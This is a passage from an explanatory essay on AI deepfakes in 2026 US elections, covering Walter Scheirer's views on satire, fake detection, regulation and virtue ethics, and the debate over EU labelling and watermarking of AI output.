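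The group calls its totals an undercount, and the ads it misses are unlikely to be typical. Staff can find an ad that looks strange or that a reporter has written about, but they may never notice a seamless fake. The count also leaves out most unpaid posts. *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, from the polling site FiftyPlusOne, describes how AI videos of the California candidate Spencer Pratt and his opponents, often in comic-book scenes, helped make him prominent. Fans made many of the videos and Pratt shared them, which is an example of the participatory fakery Scheirer describes.

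Farid's estimate of the quantity of fakes is far higher. He told CBS News that half of the content people widely view on the internet is fake. That figure covers much more than politics, and it could be true even if most fakes are jokes, as Scheirer claims.

### Whether people believe them

Campaign professionals and researchers disagree about whether voters can spot a fake. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), some operatives say that most voters can now tell what is real and that campaigns risk a backlash if they try to mislead them. CNS Maryland cites a Pew Research Center survey from September 2025 in which more than half of Americans were not confident that they could detect AI-generated content. The survey measured confidence, which is a poor guide to skill, and the operatives have a professional interest in thinking well of voters. Farid's perceptual studies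 are better evidence, but only on whether people can spot a fake from the image or sound alone.

Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

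Outside a laboratory, people also judge by context. In one ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue about God and gender. Most viewers could probably tell from the crayon that the scene was staged, but they could still think the monologue fairly summarized Talarico's views. Talarico complained that the ads were "lying about a candidate".

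PolitiFact reports that in March 2026 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee ran another ad, which showed an AI-generated Talarico reading posts from his X account. Talarico had written the posts but never recorded the clips, so a viewer who thought the video was real would be misled about the recording but not about what he had written.

Much of a deepfake's effect does not depend on whether viewers believe the video is real. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan group, told Rogelberg that voters who recognize an ad as AI may still absorb its misinformation. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist who studies political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that those of 2024 seemed to stir up partisan hostility and fix misleading views of candidates "quite effectively". He was right to be cautious, because hostile voters are also more likely to seek out and share such material.

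Ridout also worries that voters will be tempted to decide they don't know what to believe, and so believe nothing. Experts raised the same concern in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), an Axios article from September. This general doubt differs from the liar's dividend because it doesn't depend on a liar. It could grow even if every voter became better at spotting fakes, because a habit of suspicion makes people reject some real recordings too.

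### Whether they change votes

There was little sign in the midterms that AI ads won elections, and Javaid (2026) concluded in an NPR report, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, that the ads had not swayed voters. Talarico, one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas, and Republicans, who had paid for most of the AI ads, lost heavily. Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

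A local race in the fall of 2025 ended the same way. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* reports that three Republican-endorsed men running for school board near Columbus, Ohio, published AI-generated clips of their three Democratic-backed opponents, all women, saying outrageous things. People argued over whether the clips were dangerous deception or lighthearted fun, and the men lost.

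Results like these show that deepfakes don't reliably win elections, but they don't show that the ads had no effect. One party bought most of the ads, so their effect is hard to separate from everything else that went badly for that party in 2026. An ad might have gained Paxton a point in a race he lost by more, or it might have annoyed people and lost him a point. FiftyPlusOne says a growing body of evidence suggests that this kind of advertising might backfire.

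To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to show the ad to a random half of a group of voters, show the other half something else, and compare how the two halves then rated the candidates. Even a good experiment would measure opinions soon after people had paid full attention to one ad, and those opinions may not predict how they vote weeks later. It also wouldn't measure the effect of a fake like the Biden call, which aimed to keep people at home and could work without changing anyone's opinion of a candidate.

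Scheirer argues that obvious alterations "tend to resonate better" with an audience that already sympathizes with the message, and that successful deceitful memes amplify bad information as they spread. A cartoonish Talarico with a crayon is much closer to that kind of fake than to the Zelensky video. If Javaid is right that such ads did not sway voters, the obvious fakes of 2026 failed to do so as well. They may still have excited people who were going to vote Republican anyway, which is all that Scheirer's point about sympathetic audiences requires.

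## His advice on chatbots, creative AI and judging what is online

Scheirer regards generative AI as one more medium for telling stories. In 2023 he told Nautilus that these systems make the internet resemble a dreamscape. He wondered how much of human life is in chatbots' hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that engineers usually treat as errors to remove, and said very few people were studying this. The question is reasonable, because the systems learn from text and pictures that people made, and even their mistakes recombine that material. But a chatbot draws on the work of millions of people, while a dream comes from one person's life, so it would be hard to say whose imagination a hallucination reveals.

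The public radio show To the Best of Our Knowledge repeated its version of the interview, *Does AI dream?* (2024), in November 2024 and September 2025, so some listeners heard his 2023 views almost two years later.

### Replicas of the dead and AI art

The Nautilus interviewer brought up "resurrection deepfakes", meaning chatbots or other replicas of people who have died. Scheirer compared them to spirit photography, which was popular in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A spirit photographer took a customer's portrait, then exposed the same film to an old photograph of a dead relative. This double exposure made the relative appear in the print as a ghost. Scheirer saw the same wish to keep in touch with the dead in today's replicas, and thought McLuhan would probably be happy with them.

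The comparison with spirit photography explains the appeal of replicas, but leaves out the fraud. Some spirit photographers sold their prints as evidence of real ghosts, and in 1869 the New York authorities took William Mumler, the best-known American spirit photographer, to court. Chatbot replicas also differ from the photographs because a bereaved person can talk to one every night and hear things the dead person never said.

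Scheirer is most enthusiastic about AI in art. According to Notre Dame News' *Walter Scheirer*, a list of his press appearances, he said in a December 2023 television interview that AI and human creativity are not mutually exclusive. In March 2025, he told ThinkND about an AI art gallery he had organized the year before. Professional artists, amateurs and people with no connection to the field sent in work, and many used AI to comment on AI. He said the artists were using AI as a new medium and that it was not displacing them. The gallery is weak evidence about displacement, though, because people who have lost commissions to an image generator are unlikely to submit work made with one.

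### What he said in March 2025

Early in the ThinkND conversation, Scheirer said that much of the dispute about fake news comes down to partisan politics. He then said that general use of generative AI is speech, which the US Constitution strongly protects, so broad controls would move the country toward tyranny. He also suspected that people who propose such controls often want to silence their opponents.

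He made an exception for deepfake pornography. He praised state laws against it, including Indiana's, because the images are increasingly used to target and bully girls in middle and high schools and carry no important message. In his 2023 interviews, he had spoken mostly about the character of the people using the tools. By supporting these laws, he also conceded that some fakes do serious harm even when everyone knows they are fake.

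Claire Hill, one of the student interviewers, asked whether detection algorithms could support transparency rules. Scheirer was wary, partly because an obvious satirical meme is technically fake, so even a detector that made no errors could help people get a political opponent's posts removed.

Hill had also compared how the United States, China and the European Union approach AI. Scheirer called the Chinese system heavy-handed, but said that China's software was as good as America's and that it lagged only in making advanced chips. He thought the EU was holding itself back with too many rules, many of them speculative. He especially dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI would improve itself ever faster until it far surpassed people. He called this "a fake thing on the internet" and said big technology companies promote it to get regulations that suit them. But a company's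 motive for spreading a prediction doesn't make it false. His other reason was that the technology was nowhere near superintelligence, but that was a judgment about AI in March 2025, not about how quickly it would improve afterwards.

When the students asked about developers' duties, Scheirer named alienation as the biggest ethical concern. He said programmers want to keep people in virtual spaces, and time there takes them away from their families and neighbors. He said an online friendship with someone in Asia is good, but it shouldn't replace friendships on campus.

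This is the clearest change from 2023, when he told Nautilus that many online fakes exist because people want to connect. The two views are compatible, since a meme can bring strangers together even if the hours they spend on memes leave less time for their neighbors. But the later view complicates his cheerful remark about replicas of the dead, because time spent with a replica could easily replace time with living people.

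Scheirer was unimpressed by ChatGPT, which he considered another business productivity tool. As a search tool it gave him about the same results as Google, so he used it alongside other search engines. It sometimes returned false information, but he said Google searches had always done that too. He thought it was useful for clerical work such as form letters, and best at writing computer code. He did not expect programmers to disappear, because software libraries had caused the same fear decades earlier and computer science still needs a few people who can write low-level machine instructions. He had seen no evidence of displaced workers, though he acknowledged that layoffs might come.

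AI systems have advanced a great deal since then, so this is a poor guide to those of late 2026. His comparison with Google also overlooks a difference that matters for judging fakes. Search results show who published each page, but a chatbot can merge several sources, including jokes, into one fluent answer without the reader ever learning which were which.

### How he would judge a post

Scheirer's first piece of advice is to look for meaning beyond what a post literally says or shows, which follows from his account of satire. This advice helps much less with a realistic picture of something that never happened, because the picture has no further meaning to find.

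Scheirer would look beyond the global platforms for facts. In June 2024 he told The Progressive, a political magazine, that older media tend to be more trustworthy than social media.

This advice seems to conflict with his criticism of the press. He complained to IEEE Spectrum that major news outlets portray themselves as the last firewall of democracy, although they have had a problem with fake news from the beginning. On the ThinkND podcast, he said the media had trashed AI art tools.

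The two positions are consistent if his praise is only comparative. A newspaper can fall for a hacker's story about satellites and still be more reliable than a feed in which nobody checks anything. He rejects the claim that newspapers are guardians of the truth, but he regularly helps reporters debunk pictures. Readers still need a way to tell a careful news report from a careless one. They can start by looking for the original source of a claim, which the Associated Press's *It's International Fact-Checking Day. Refresh your AI identification skills* also recommends for social media. The AP also advises people to slow down before sharing and to read the comments, where someone may already have found the source. It warns that certainty is not always possible.

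### Whether six fingers still give a fake away

In March 2024, fact-checkers at USA Today and Check Your Fact both asked Scheirer about an image of Donald Trump leading a crowd. Check Your Fact's article, *Viral Image Purporting To Show Trump Leading Crowd Is AI Generated* (Sellers, 2024), reported that a detector rated the picture 91.3% likely to be AI-generated. Scheirer said the version on Facebook was a lower-resolution copy of a picture from X. The blurring hid some obvious faults in the original, where several people were badly disfigured. It therefore helps to find the sharpest copy before looking for such faults.

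In April, USA Today asked Scheirer about a picture that showed Trump with Jeffrey Epstein and the musician Diddy, and he pointed to the fingers in it. The newspaper called the picture a combination of AI and editing in its headline, which Notre Dame News' *ND in the News* reproduces.

Scheirer looked at labels and badges as well as hands when judging whether images were AI-generated. Check Your Fact's *Facebook Image Purporting To Show Human Meat For Sale Is AI-Generated* (2024) describes a picture that a detector had rated as unlikely to be AI. Scheirer disagreed because the package labels were gibberish, with patches of visual noise, and some hands had five fingers while others had four. In Check Your Fact's *Image Of Trump Appearing To Be Apprehended By Police Is AI-Generated* (2024), he noticed that one officer seemed to be wearing two different badges.

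In August Scheirer found a woman with six fingers in a picture of Trump with Black supporters. Its maker, Soal, told USA Today that people could see it was digital art or check the page it came from, which identified Soal as an AI creator (Sellers, 2024, *Viral Image Of Trump Posing With Black Female Supporters Is AI-Generated*). Many people saw the picture without the page, which makes it a good example of the misunderstanding Scheirer describes.

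Odd hands can also lead people to reject real photographs. Lead Stories' *People's Hands In Walz's for Trump Image* (2024) concerns a family photograph that an X user mocked as AI because some people seemed to have four fingers. A better copy showed no such irregularities, and one woman's little finger was out of view. In another case, someone added a sixth finger to Evan Vucci's news photograph of Trump at the rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, and people used the altered copy as proof that the real event was fake. PolitiFact's *No, this isn't an AI-generated photo of Trump* noted in 2024 that AI had already become better at drawing hands.

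Extra fingers, an old sign of AI images, still helped a viewer spot a fake at least once in 2026. Fake images of Trump kissing a White House aide drew millions of views that September, and *Images of Trump kissing Natalie Harp went viral. They're AI-generated fakes* (Nover and Waldvogel, 2026) reports that a commenter on X noticed a sixth finger. Some people believed the images anyway. The case is also weak evidence of how often AI fakes have extra fingers, because a fake with perfect hands is less likely to be caught and written about.

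Hany Farid's perceptual studies are better evidence on that question. They found that people could no longer reliably tell real images from fake ones. An extra finger in a sharp, original copy is still a good reason to suspect an image, but normal hands don't show that it is real.

### Virtue before rules

Scheirer puts the user's character first because he thinks the problem is older than the technology. People also misused darkrooms and Photoshop, so a rule aimed at the newest tool would not end the misuse. He thinks such a rule could also suppress satire.

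He develops the positive side of this argument with the computer scientist Louisa Conwill and the bioengineer Megan Levis Scheirer. *Virtue in Virtual Spaces* (Conwill, Levis Scheirer and Scheirer, 2024) uses eight themes of Catholic social teaching, the church's body of thought about justice and the common good, as a framework for designing technology. It also draws on virtue ethics, which focuses on how habits shape a person's character. On this view, a social media platform matters morally because its features train its users' habits and imagination.

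On the ThinkND podcast, Scheirer talked about two of the themes, solidarity and subsidiarity. Solidarity means commitment to the good of other people, and he asked whether AI could help communities organize or address poverty. Subsidiarity means that the smallest community able to handle a matter should handle it. He applies this to the platforms, where communities have too little control over their own spaces and conversations reach the whole world unnecessarily. He would like a more distributed internet in which communities have their own norms and perhaps their own special-purpose AI.

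Scheirer wants virtuous designers as well as virtuous users, so the common objection that individual virtue cannot replace good platform design misses part of his position. He told the podcast that Conwill was working on methods for building virtue into software. When students in his technology ethics course complain about their apps, he asks why they don't build alternatives. His answer is weaker on the large platforms that already exist. A student can build a kinder network, but the student's friends will probably stay where everyone else is, and Scheirer said the big question was whether a community would want to use such software.

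Subsidiarity doesn't rule out law either, because in Catholic teaching a larger authority should help when smaller ones cannot manage. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, made a practical case for such help in The Progressive, probably in the same feature as Scheirer. In *One Question* (Schroeder, 2024), she said that people should check facts before sharing them, but that deepfakes of politicians can be far too convincing for individuals to detect. She therefore assigned much more responsibility to AI developers, who can block such material, and to platforms, which can label it.

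Russell (2026), in the University of California, Davis magazine article *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?*, describes new communication research on the limits and drawbacks of relying on individuals' constant skepticism to address a systemic problem.

### The dispute over EU labels

The European Union put more of the burden on companies in 2026. From 2 August, it required both the providers of AI systems and those who deploy them to label content that looks authentic but isn't (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). Seventeen months earlier, Scheirer had criticized EU regulation in general.

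Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, responded by watermarking Claude's text, which angered many users. A chatbot writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, from several likely options. A watermark makes the chatbot slightly more likely to choose certain options, and someone with the key that identifies them can later count them. Suppose the key marks half of the options as favored at each step. Ordinary writing would then contain about 500 favored words in every 1,000, give or take 16, and a text with 600 would almost certainly carry the watermark. In a 20-word message, 12 favored words could easily occur by chance. Heavy editing can also remove the pattern.

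The technology writer Mike Masnick attacked the rule in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026). He starts from much the same premise as Scheirer, that the feared wave of deceptive deepfakes never really arrived. Masnick worries that people hostile to all AI will use watermarks to accuse honest writers of cheating. A watermark shows only that someone used AI, not whether it edited a draft or wrote the whole thing. He also thinks Anthropic went further than the law seems to require.

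Masnick is right that a watermark cannot distinguish honest from dishonest use, but he dismisses deepfakes too broadly, given the sexual images and voice fraud that already harm people. The accusations he fears also depend on the public having a working detector. In December, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that big technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist formerly at OpenAI, was pleased that the law had passed but disappointed that the public had no effective detection tools.

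Labeling avoids one of Scheirer's main objections to regulation, because a labeled joke can stay online. It could also help with the misunderstandings he describes. If Soal's picture had carried a lasting mark, people who had never seen Soal's page could have learned that the picture was AI art, which they could not have found out just by being more virtuous.

However, the mark has to survive copying, and platforms have to display it. Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reported experts' warnings that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement. The Associated Press cautions that watermarks are often easy to remove, so a picture without one may still be fake.
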